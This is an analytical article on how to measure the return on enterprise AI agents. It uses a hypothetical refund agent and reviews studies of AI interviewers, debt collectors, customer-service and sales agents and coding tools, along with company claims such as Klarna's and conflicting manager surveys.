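About 93% of participants in a May 2026 McKinsey survey had exceeded their AI budgets, according to MarketScale's *60% of agentic AI costs go to response refinement*. Blake (2026), in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*, mistakenly attributes the figure to a KPMG survey.

The confusion probably arose because two separate statistics are both 62%. In KPMG's US survey for the third quarter, 62% of organisations were building, testing or deploying agents. McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget* gives the 93% in the same sentence as the other 62%, the share of organisations that had moved from experimenting with AI to using it. KPMG's summary of its US results includes no figure for budget overruns.

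McKinsey's 93% figure covers AI in general and doesn't distinguish a company that went 2% over budget from one that spent three times its budget. Budgets for a new technology are often little more than guesses, so exceeding one may reflect a poor forecast rather than waste. McKinsey also advises companies on these costs and says that thoughtful companies can cut them by 20–30%.

KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,145 senior leaders online in 20 countries between 28 April and 25 May. About a quarter said their organisation had scaled back or narrowed its use of agents because the expected costs had begun to outweigh the value. A similar share said it had delayed or paused its use for that reason, bringing the total to 49%. Roughly another fifth said their organisation had questioned its use of agents for the same reason but changed nothing.

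This differs from exceeding a budget, because a company can stay within budget and still stop an agent that achieves too little, or overspend on one that earns back its full cost. So the 49% is more relevant to ROI than the 93%, although it also shows that about half of these companies were keeping track.

Many lacked the means to do so well. Only 35% told KPMG that they could fully see and actively monitor what their AI cost to run, and 40% had budgets for usage or tokens. KPMG's *Growing adoption signals progress as cost visibility and accountability drive AI value* (2026) adds that 23% struggled with usage-based costs. KPMG sells advice on all of this, but it asked about specific practices, which leaves less room for optimism than asking whether a company manages its costs well.

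The best-known budget overrun involves employees' use of AI rather than one agent. ITPro's *UK business leaders have a 'limited understanding' of AI usage costs* reports that Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months after encouraging staff to use the technology. Uber then capped AI spending at $1,500 per employee per month.

A cap works only if it takes effect quickly. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) found that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that exceeded its approved cost. The refund agent's model and tools cost about $200 a day. If a fault raised that tenfold and the retailer took five days to react, the retailer would spend an extra $9,000, more than half of the month's net gain. A spending limit set with the model's supplier would stop the overspending automatically,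 though it would also stop the refunds.

### Paying by seat, by use or by result

Companies used to buy most software for a fixed fee per user, or seat. The supplier absorbed the cost of heavy use, so customers did not see it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI moved some services from flat subscriptions to charges based on use, according to *CEOs stung by surprise costs begin scaling back AI initiatives* (2026). A supplier can also charge for each case its agent resolves.

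Suppose three suppliers offer the retailer the same agent. The first charges for usage, which averages 60 cents per request, the second charges a flat $7,500 a month, and the third charges $1.20 per resolved request.

| Pricing | Normal month | Requests need twice as much computing | The agent resolves only 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By use | $6,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Flat fee | $7,500 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
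| Per resolved request | $8,400 | $8,400 | $6,000 |

Paying by result costs $2,400 more than paying by use in a normal month and reduces the net gain to $14,500. In return, the supplier bears the risk that requests need more computing or that the agent resolves fewer of them. That is good value for a retailer that doesn't yet know how its agent will perform. After six months of steady results, the retailer may prefer to pay by use and save the $2,400 a month.

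The return then depends heavily on how the contract defines "resolved". If it means that the customer stopped writing, the retailer pays for customers who gave up. A better definition would exclude any request that the customer reopens within two weeks or successfully disputes with the bank, or that staff have to correct. The retailer should count resolved requests from its own records, because the supplier has an interest in a generous count.

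A supplier that returns its fee for wrong decisions covers very little of the retailer's loss. For 140 wrong refunds, the supplier would return $168, while the errors cost the retailer $5,600.

Paying by result can also encourage errors. If the supplier adjusts the agent to close 200 more doubtful requests a month instead of passing them to staff, the supplier earns another $240. The retailer saves $1,200 in staff costs, but if 50 of those decisions are wrong, it loses $2,000. The contract should let the retailer decide when the agent passes a request to staff.

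McKinsey recommends that companies judge AI by measures such as the cost of each insurance claim processed, rather than by tokens used. An owner can do this under any of the three pricing models, and it is the only fair way to compare them.

### How Forrester calculates a return

Software companies often advertise an ROI from a "Total Economic Impact" study that they commission from the research firm Forrester. *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Microsoft’s Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), which Microsoft paid for, reports an ROI of 120% over three years and a payback period of 15 months.

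No real company earned the 120%. Forrester calculated it in four steps:

1. It interviewed eight people at six organisations and surveyed 420 people with experience of Microsoft's tools for agents.
2. It combined their answers into an invented company with 10,000 employees and $2.5 billion in yearly revenue.
3. It estimated what this company would gain and spend in each of three years, and adjusted the amounts for risk.
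4. It discounted later years, because money is worth less the longer one waits for it, and compared the totals.

| Invented company, three years | Present value |
|---|---|
| Lower spending on outside services and software | $16.2 million |
| Vacancies it doesn't fill | $8.9 million |
| Faster training of people in new jobs | $6.5 million |
| Better marketing, sales and customer service | $5.7 million |
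| Fewer employees leaving | $4.9 million |
| New products and markets | $2.4 million |
| **Total benefits** | **$44.5 million** |
| Developing agents | $15.1 million |
| Planning, deployment and management | $2.6 million |
| Subscriptions and use | $2.5 million |
| **Total costs** | **$20.2 million** |

Some of Forrester's choices are careful. It counts labour savings only where someone leaves and the company doesn't replace them, so it doesn't treat every saved hour as cash. It halves the value of faster training because some of the saved time won't go into useful work. It also counts only the profit on additional sales, at a 7.33% margin, rather than the revenue.

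The total still depends heavily on the third year. Before discounting, benefits are $2.9 million in the first year, $16.0 million in the second and $38.1 million in the third, which is two-thirds of the total. Forrester says it is "still early days" for agents, and some of the uses it describes had not yet appeared, so much of the third-year figure must be a forecast. The yearly amounts are consistent with a discount rate of 10%. At that rate, the ROI would be about 38% if benefits stopped growing after the second year and costs stayed the same.

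Everyone in the survey had used Microsoft's tools, so it probably included few companies that tried agents and gave up. The survey also had no comparison group, so a company could credit its agents with a cut in outside spending that it would have made anyway. None of the three cost headings is for agents' mistakes, which make up 22% of the refund agent's costs.

Forrester presents the study as a framework for estimating a return, which is a sensible way to use it. An owner can copy the list of benefits and costs, add a line for errors, and replace every number with one from their own company. Any line the owner can't fill in should stay at zero until someone has measured it. For the refund agent, most of the six benefits would then be zero.

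### Measuring adoption from usage data

The refund agent receives every request automatically, so it saves time whether or not staff like it. Many other agents save nothing until employees choose to use them. Companies usually measure adoption by counting active users, which is a very low standard. Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts anyone who has deliberately used it at least once in the past 28 days.

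*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes using usage logs to calculate how far a group of employees has changed the way it works. It defines five stages (Notice, Attempt, Navigate, Transform and Embed), each with published thresholds. A company could then see where a team has stalled and respond accordingly, instead of learning only that usage is low.

Companies seem to need a better measure than the number of active users. Young cites data from ActivTrak, a workforce analytics company, in which 82% of AI users kept using AI from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% had made it a consistent part of their work.

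Suppose the retailer gives 20 employees an assistant that prepares the 3,000 requests the refund agent passes on each month. It saves four minutes, or $2, per request. The dashboard shows full adoption if all 20 have tried it, and the expected saving is then $6,000 a month. But if only eight use it regularly, and all 20 handle equal numbers of requests, the saving is $2,400.

Young says that nobody has checked the thresholds against real results. The accompanying software could tell a healthy group from five kinds of failed adoption, but only in artificial data where Young already knew the answer. This shows that a program can calculate the stages, but it is still unknown whether a team that reaches the last stage saves any money.

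Usage data also become less reliable when people have a reason to inflate them. Nearly two-thirds of the organisations in KPMG's second-quarter survey said they would consider incentives for employees to use AI more. Some companies have published rankings of their heaviest AI users, though McKinsey reports that several are now removing the rankings. An employee trying to climb a ranking can have an agent redo finished work, which would raise the company's bill and look like deeper adoption in the logs.

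Young would apply the method only to groups, partly because individuals who feel watched won't produce honest data. Measuring groups reduces the temptation to cheat but doesn't remove it, since managers can have targets for their teams.

The retailer could test the idea with its own records. It would place each team in one of the five stages, then check whether teams in the later stages spend fewer minutes per request than they did before they had the assistant, without making more errors. If they don't, the stages measure only activity, and the retailer should leave them out of its ROI calculation.

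## Returns found in experiments, company data and surveys

The refund agent's figures are invented, so an owner will want to know what returns real agents have produced. Most studies measure only part of the return, such as job offers, repaid debts or finished code, and leave out much of the cost of building, checking and correcting the agent. The most reliable studies randomly assign cases to the agent or to people.

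### Job interviews and debt collection

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested an AI voice agent that interviewed applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions received 70,884 applications. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, reports that the main comparison covered 53,660 of them, each randomly assigned to the agent or a human recruiter. The agent conducted its interviews alone. A recruiter then reviewed every interview and decided whether to make an offer.

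Applicants interviewed by a person received an offer in 8.70% of cases, compared with 9.73% for those the agent interviewed, an increase of 12%. In the agent's group, 18% more applicants started the job and 17% more stayed at least a month. The firm's own recruiters had expected the opposite. About 60% of them predicted that the agent's interviews would be worse, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

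On a three-point scale, recruiters gave the agent's interviews an average of 2.01 and their own 1.90. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those the agent had interviewed were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. Recruiters might have been more generous towards interviews they hadn't conducted, but that should have let in weaker candidates. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, add that the people hired were no less productive. They attribute the gain to consistency. When 131 recruiters each interview in their own way, some of the difference between two applicants comes from their interviewers, and the agent removes much of that.

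The agent didn't make hiring faster. Among successful remote applicants, the typical interview took place after 0.32 days with the agent and 0.51 days with a recruiter. But recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide, compared with 2.6 days when they had done the interview themselves. The whole process took 22 days instead of 19, though the difference could be due to chance.

The savings were also modest, because recruiters' wages in the Philippines are low. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview there costs $2.48 and an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the agent.

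| Cost of a human interview | Cost of an AI interview | Interviews needed to recover the $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.48 | $1.30 | About 8,500 |
| $2.48 | $2.06 | About 23,800 |
| $2.48 | $3.03 | Never |
| $6.37 | $1.30 | About 2,000 |

The firm provided the data but took no part in the analysis, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended. The result covers one firm and one kind of job. Jabarian thinks voice agents currently suit large numbers of structured interviews. Applicants refused to talk to an AI in 5% of the agent's interviews, and the technology failed in 7%.

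*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in debt collection. It studied a Chinese consumer lender that had used AI since 2018 to call borrowers who were late with a payment. The AI made the calls on its own and could answer simple questions, warn of the consequences and ask for a promise to pay.

Each month the lender took a random tenth of its larger new cases and assigned half of them to the AI for the first four days of calling, then to people. People handled the other half throughout. By the fifth day after the due date, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount, a shortfall of 24%. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 but was still 0.7 points a year later. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments.

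In a second comparison, Choi and colleagues examined what happened when people didn't take over from the AI. The lender left almost all debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less to the AI permanently, so the researchers compared debts just below that amount with debts just above it. The AI was 9 points behind after a month and about 5 points behind after a year.

Some of the human advantage came from tactics a lender may not want to copy. Human callers phoned more often, and after the first few days they were much more likely to call a borrower's parents or colleagues. But the AI was already 9 points behind on the first day, when hardly any callers contacted parents or colleagues. On the first call a borrower answered, the AI was 21 points less likely to obtain a promise to pay, and borrowers were more likely to break promises made to the AI than those made to a person.

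The AI cost less than human callers, but the callers were still the better investment after wages, except on small debts, where the two were about equal. The comparison leaves out the cost of developing the software, which would make the AI look worse, and the cost of recruiting and training callers, which would make it look better.

In autumn 2021, an upgraded version of the software collected 3 points more by day 5. The people who took over on day 6 then collected 3 points less, because the easier borrowers had already paid, so the total hardly changed. A lender that measured only the AI's collections would have overestimated the gain from the upgrade.

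The age of the technology probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. The debt caller sorted each reply into one of seven categories and chose from prepared scripts, which it read in a plainly synthetic voice. The interviewer used a language model and could follow up on what an applicant said. The debt study is therefore not a sound basis for predicting what a voice agent built in late 2026 would collect.

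The task probably matters too. Job applicants gain by answering well, while borrowers have to be persuaded to pay. Borrowers may also feel less bound by a promise made to a machine, and better speech recognition wouldn't necessarily change that. People made the final decision on every job applicant, whereas the debt caller had to get borrowers to pay by itself. A trial of a current voice agent on overdue debts would show how much of the gap was due to the old software.

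The refund agent does both kinds of work, since it offers customers something they want when it pays a valid claim and asks them to accept a loss when it refuses a claim. The debt study is a good reason to count refused customers' purchases over the following year as well as their complaints.

### Customer service and refunds

The most detailed trial in customer service took place in August 2024 on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, where an agent answered customers itself (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, 2026). *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an Alibaba test from early 2024 of an assistant that only suggested replies for new staff to use.

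The trial covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats over 17 days. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise the agent on routine chats while handling all other chats themselves. The other 345 worked without the agent. Only about 6% of the chats were routine enough for the agent.

| Chats | Length | Customer's rating, out of 5 | Customers who wrote again within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
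| Suitable for the agent | 16.8% shorter | 0.41 lower | No clear change |
| Not suitable, handled by the same workers | 1.8% shorter | 0.09 higher | No clear change |
| All chats | 3.2% shorter | No clear change | No clear change |

The small improvement in the second row came from staff who could give more attention to difficult customers. An owner who measured only the agent's own chats would miss this improvement.

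The 3.2% is about 15 seconds per chat, and it probably saved Alibaba little money at the time, because workers were paid per chat and earned credit for a routine chat whether they or the agent handled it. A company that pays this way has to lower the rate per chat to turn shorter chats into savings, and the trial didn't test a lower rate.

The agent finished 35% of its chats alone. A person took over the other 65%, because a monitoring program raised an alarm or the worker chose to step in. Wang and colleagues matched each of these chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start.

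| What happened in the agent's chat | Share | Length | Rating | Customers who wrote again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |
| Alarm: the problem was too hard for it | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Alarm: the customer was upset | 9% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points more |
| The worker stepped in first | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points fewer |

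Customers served by the agent alone rated the service almost a full point lower, even though they were no more likely to write again, which suggests that it had solved their problems. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent's manner lowered the ratings. Only 17% of all chats were rated, so customers who left no rating may have been less dissatisfied.

The alarm for upset customers usually went off late in the chat. The workers who then took over wrote less, replied more slowly and offered fewer solutions than in other chats they took over. Wang and colleagues conclude that people should step in sooner. That is sensible advice, but the matching may exaggerate the damage. The study paired chats on 12 features of the customer, the worker and the chat, but a customer who loses patience with an AI agent might have lost patience with a person too.

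The refund agent would not be worth running if it needed as much help as Alibaba's did. If it resolved 35% of requests rather than 70%, it would save $21,000 a month in staff costs. It would cost $22,300 a month, assuming half as many wrong refunds and no change in other costs, so the retailer would lose $1,300 a month. Alibaba's agent dates from 2024, and current models would probably finish more chats without help. The retailer can measure its own agent's resolution rate during the weeks when the agent works alongside staff.

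In *When AI Decides*, Wu, Fang and colleagues tested an AI refund agent with nearly one million customers of a large e-commerce platform. When some customers wanted to return goods, the agent examined the evidence and offered a partial refund that let them keep the item. The others had to send the item back for a full refund, as usual. The platform paid out more in refunds under the new policy, but its profit rose because it spent less on processing returns and customers bought more afterwards.

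The trial introduced the agent and the partial refunds together, so the agent may not account for all of the benefit. Giving customers a partial refund and letting them keep a kettle saves the return postage, whoever makes the offer. To measure the agent's own effect, the platform would need a third group that received similar offers from staff or from a simple rule, such as a 60% refund on anything under $50.

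Wu and colleagues also found signs that customers had begun to use the policy strategically. Suppose the retailer normally refunds $45 for a kettle, pays $12 to get it back and resells it for $20, for a net cost of $37. Letting the customer keep the kettle with a partial refund of $27 saves $10 per return. But the retailer loses the full $27 whenever a customer who would have kept the kettle without complaint claims a refund because it is easy. About 37 such claims for every 100 genuine ones would cancel the savings. Word of an easy refund takes time to spread, so a trial of a few months may end before these losses build up.

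### Sales

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial on 100 live websites between May and September 2026. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to a version of the site with no agent, with the sales agent Javo, or with an agent that used a leading general-purpose model and the same tools as Javo. The agents talked to visitors without human approval. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

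Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo, which should make buyers cautious, but the comparison with no agent is strong. It includes every visitor, even those who ignored the agent or found it annoying and left. However, it measures revenue rather than profit. A shop with a 30% margin keeps $3 of each additional $10, before paying for the agent and any returned goods.

The other comparisons count only visitors who chose to chat. Among these, Javo turned 21.6% more into buyers than the general-purpose agent did. On 20 sites with staffed live chat, Javo converted 11.26% of chatting visitors, compared with 11.20% for human sales staff, and each conversation cost 1.8% as much as one with staff. The test ruled out Javo being more than 7% worse than the staff, but it doesn't show that Javo was better. A pushy agent could also do well on this measure by scaring off everyone except determined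 buyers.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the task. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which an online retail platform added generative AI to seven parts of its business, including customer service, advertising and product search. The effect on sales ranged from no detectable change to a 16.3% increase.

| Study | Agent's task | Who else took part | Compared with | Main result |
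|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | Job interviews | Recruiters made every decision | Human interviewers | 12% more job offers |
| Choi and colleagues | Calls about late payments | Nobody for four days, then human callers | Human callers throughout | 24% less collected by day 5, about 1% less after a year |
| Wang and colleagues | Routine customer chats | Workers supervised and took over 65% | Workers without the agent | Chats 16.8% shorter, ratings 0.41 lower |
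| Wu and colleagues | Offers of partial refunds | The customer could accept or not | Full refund after return | Higher profit |
| Tannenbaum | Selling on websites | Nobody approved its messages | No agent | 10.0% more revenue per visitor |

### Where the gains in software go

Agents are furthest ahead in programming, so the gap between activity and results is easiest to see there. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) found a similar rise in activity in marketing, where people working with AI agents each made 50% more advertisements than people working with other people. This extra output is valuable only if the advertisements sell products and people use the programs.

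METR's 2025 experiment is the best-known reason to doubt that AI speeds up programmers. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The measured slowdown is now out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025. In February 2026 METR published estimates from a repeat with later tools. Developers from the first study were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had kept tasks out of the experiment that they were unwilling to do without AI. The developers' mistaken belief in 2025 still matters because company accounts and surveys depend on what people believe.

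*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief ordered a doubling of output, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product). The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per developer a month, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise.

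AI didn't cause all of the doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with their coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% gain, made up of a jump of about 12% when a developer started and a further gain as they used AI more. Two stricter methods put the average effect of starting at only about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant. These methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

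The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Productive people may find more to do with AI, so a light user who used it more wouldn't necessarily triple their output. EY's link between controls and savings likewise doesn't show that controls cause savings.

After the doubling, each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The stable rate of reversals is reassuring, but a reversal happens only when somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change. Code that works but is hard to maintain will not affect the reversal rate for years.

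The cost rose much faster than the output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. If AI raised output by 46%, each developer produced about 14 additional pull requests in April, at roughly $61 each. That is cheap if a pull request saves a few hours of a developer's time, but the figure excludes the cost of the company's other AI tools and of reviewing the code. He et al. consider the company an unusually favourable case because it set no limit on AI spending and encouraged staff to experiment.

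In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub beyond pull requests, through to release. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

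| Stage | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The often-quoted 180% rise in coding activity refers to commits, which rose to 2.8 times the baseline. MIT Sloan reports that developers told Demirer they could do in minutes what used to take a day. That may well be true of writing code, but releases rose by only 30%.

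Some of the loss occurs early, because a 17-fold increase in lines includes code that is longer than necessary or that nobody keeps. Later losses occur because somebody has to review each pull request, decide whether the parts fit together, and judge when the product is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate that additional code is a poor substitute for that human effort, at 0.25 on a standard measure where 0 means it cannot substitute at all.

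The consequences are easiest to see with numbers. Suppose code and human effort count equally towards a finished release, and let *x* be the amount of code compared with before:

*output = (½ × x⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)*

The exponent of −3 follows from the 0.25. If human effort stays the same, twice as much code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much, or any larger amount, raises it by 26%, because the amount of code no longer limits the release. The equal weights are an assumption, but output has a ceiling with any weights as long as people do part of the work.

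The company that He and colleagues studied overcame the bottleneck of human review partly by checking work less closely and having software do more of the checking. Whether this was a real gain or only postponed problems depends on how good the automated reviewers are.

More releases don't guarantee more users either. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had grown in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't grown in any, and a larger share of new apps had almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

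The study has limits that matter to an ordinary company. Developers chose when to adopt AI, and the most motivated may have done so just before starting a busy project. GitHub's public projects also differ from the internal software most companies write, which a manager has usually requested and someone is waiting to use, so less of the gain may disappear at the last step.

The refund agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it decides requests twice as fast but two employees must approve every payment, customers don't get their money any sooner. The retailer should look for the slowest human step before paying for a faster agent.

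### Klarna and the wider economy

Company accounts are weaker evidence than experiments because the company chooses what to publish and when. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the most instructive case because it published figures and later partly changed its mind. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. It compared this to the work of 700 full-time staff and expected $40 million in additional profit that year. Customers resolved issues in less than 2 minutes, down from 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%.

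In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept its AI assistant. Later that year it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million.

Klarna's first announcement has several weaknesses as a return calculation. An assistant that takes two-thirds of the chats tends to get the simple ones, so the fall from 11 minutes to 2 partly reflects easier questions. The $40 million comes to about $57,000 for each of the 700 jobs, which looks like saved wages with little deducted for mistakes or lost customers. Klarna's managers later regretted the loss of quality, which is the hardest effect to quantify. The Alibaba trial similarly found no increase in repeat contacts but much lower ratings.

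The gains are hard to find in the economy as a whole. In a working paper from February 2026, the economist Nicholas Bloom and others surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that AI had no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

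This doesn't show that agents produce no return. Most of those three years passed before capable agents existed, and the survey covered every kind of AI. A profitable agent's gain can also be too small to notice. The refund agent's net gain of about $203,000 a year would be 0.2% of revenue at a retailer with $100 million in revenue, so an executive there could truthfully answer "no effect".

### Why surveys disagree about returns

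Surveys of managers have produced widely different results. SoundHound, which sells voice agents, commissioned one in which 96% said their return had met or exceeded expectations. HFS Research found that only 33% of companies' main AI programmes had met or exceeded their business case. In a 2025 Deloitte survey of 1,854 executives in Europe and the Middle East, most said a typical AI project took two to four years to achieve a satisfactory return.

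The wording alone could account for much of the gap between 96% and 33%. An expectation can be vague, and people adjust it afterwards, whereas a business case usually contains a figure and a date. The refund agent returns 12% in its first year, including the cost of building it, and takes about nine months to pay back. That exceeds expectations if its owner had hoped it would cover its costs within a year, but falls short if the business case called for payback in six months.

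The choice of respondents could explain the rest. Suppose 100 companies start an agent, 66 give up, and 33 of the remaining 34 are satisfied. Satisfaction would be 97% in a survey of companies still running agents, but 33% in a survey of every company that tried one. Both figures would be accurate, but only the second would help a company that hasn't started yet.

SoundHound has an obvious interest in a high figure. HFS Research and Deloitte sell advice about AI, and companies disappointed with AI are good customers for it, so both firms have a less obvious interest in a lower figure.

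The surveys also differ in what they cover. A company's main AI programme may include new databases, staff training and a dozen tools, and it will take longer to pay back than an agent with one narrow task. That may be why Deloitte's payback period of two to four years is so much longer than the refund agent's nine months. The nine-month figure also depends on favourable assumptions. If staff used to spend 9 minutes rather than 12 on each request the agent resolves, the payback period is 23 months, just short of Deloitte's range.

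The most famous figure, that 95% of companies' AI pilots bring no return, comes from a 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at MIT that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The group interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

The report found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. The 5% is a share of all the organisations, including those that never ran a pilot, so one in four of those that ran a pilot succeeded. These figures don't support the claim as it is usually made. Many more organisations, about 40%, had put general-purpose chatbots into use.

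The group counted a tool as successful only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Many companies never measure this, so their "no return" may only mean that nobody measured it. The sample is also small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations, it represents about three, and one more success would have raised it to almost 8%.

A failure rate of three in four would still be high, and it is plausible for 2025, when the tools were weaker and few companies had run an agent before. But it is weak evidence about agents that companies start now. A more useful survey would follow every agent that a group of companies launched in one quarter and record after a year how many were still running, how many had recovered their costs, and who had checked the figures.
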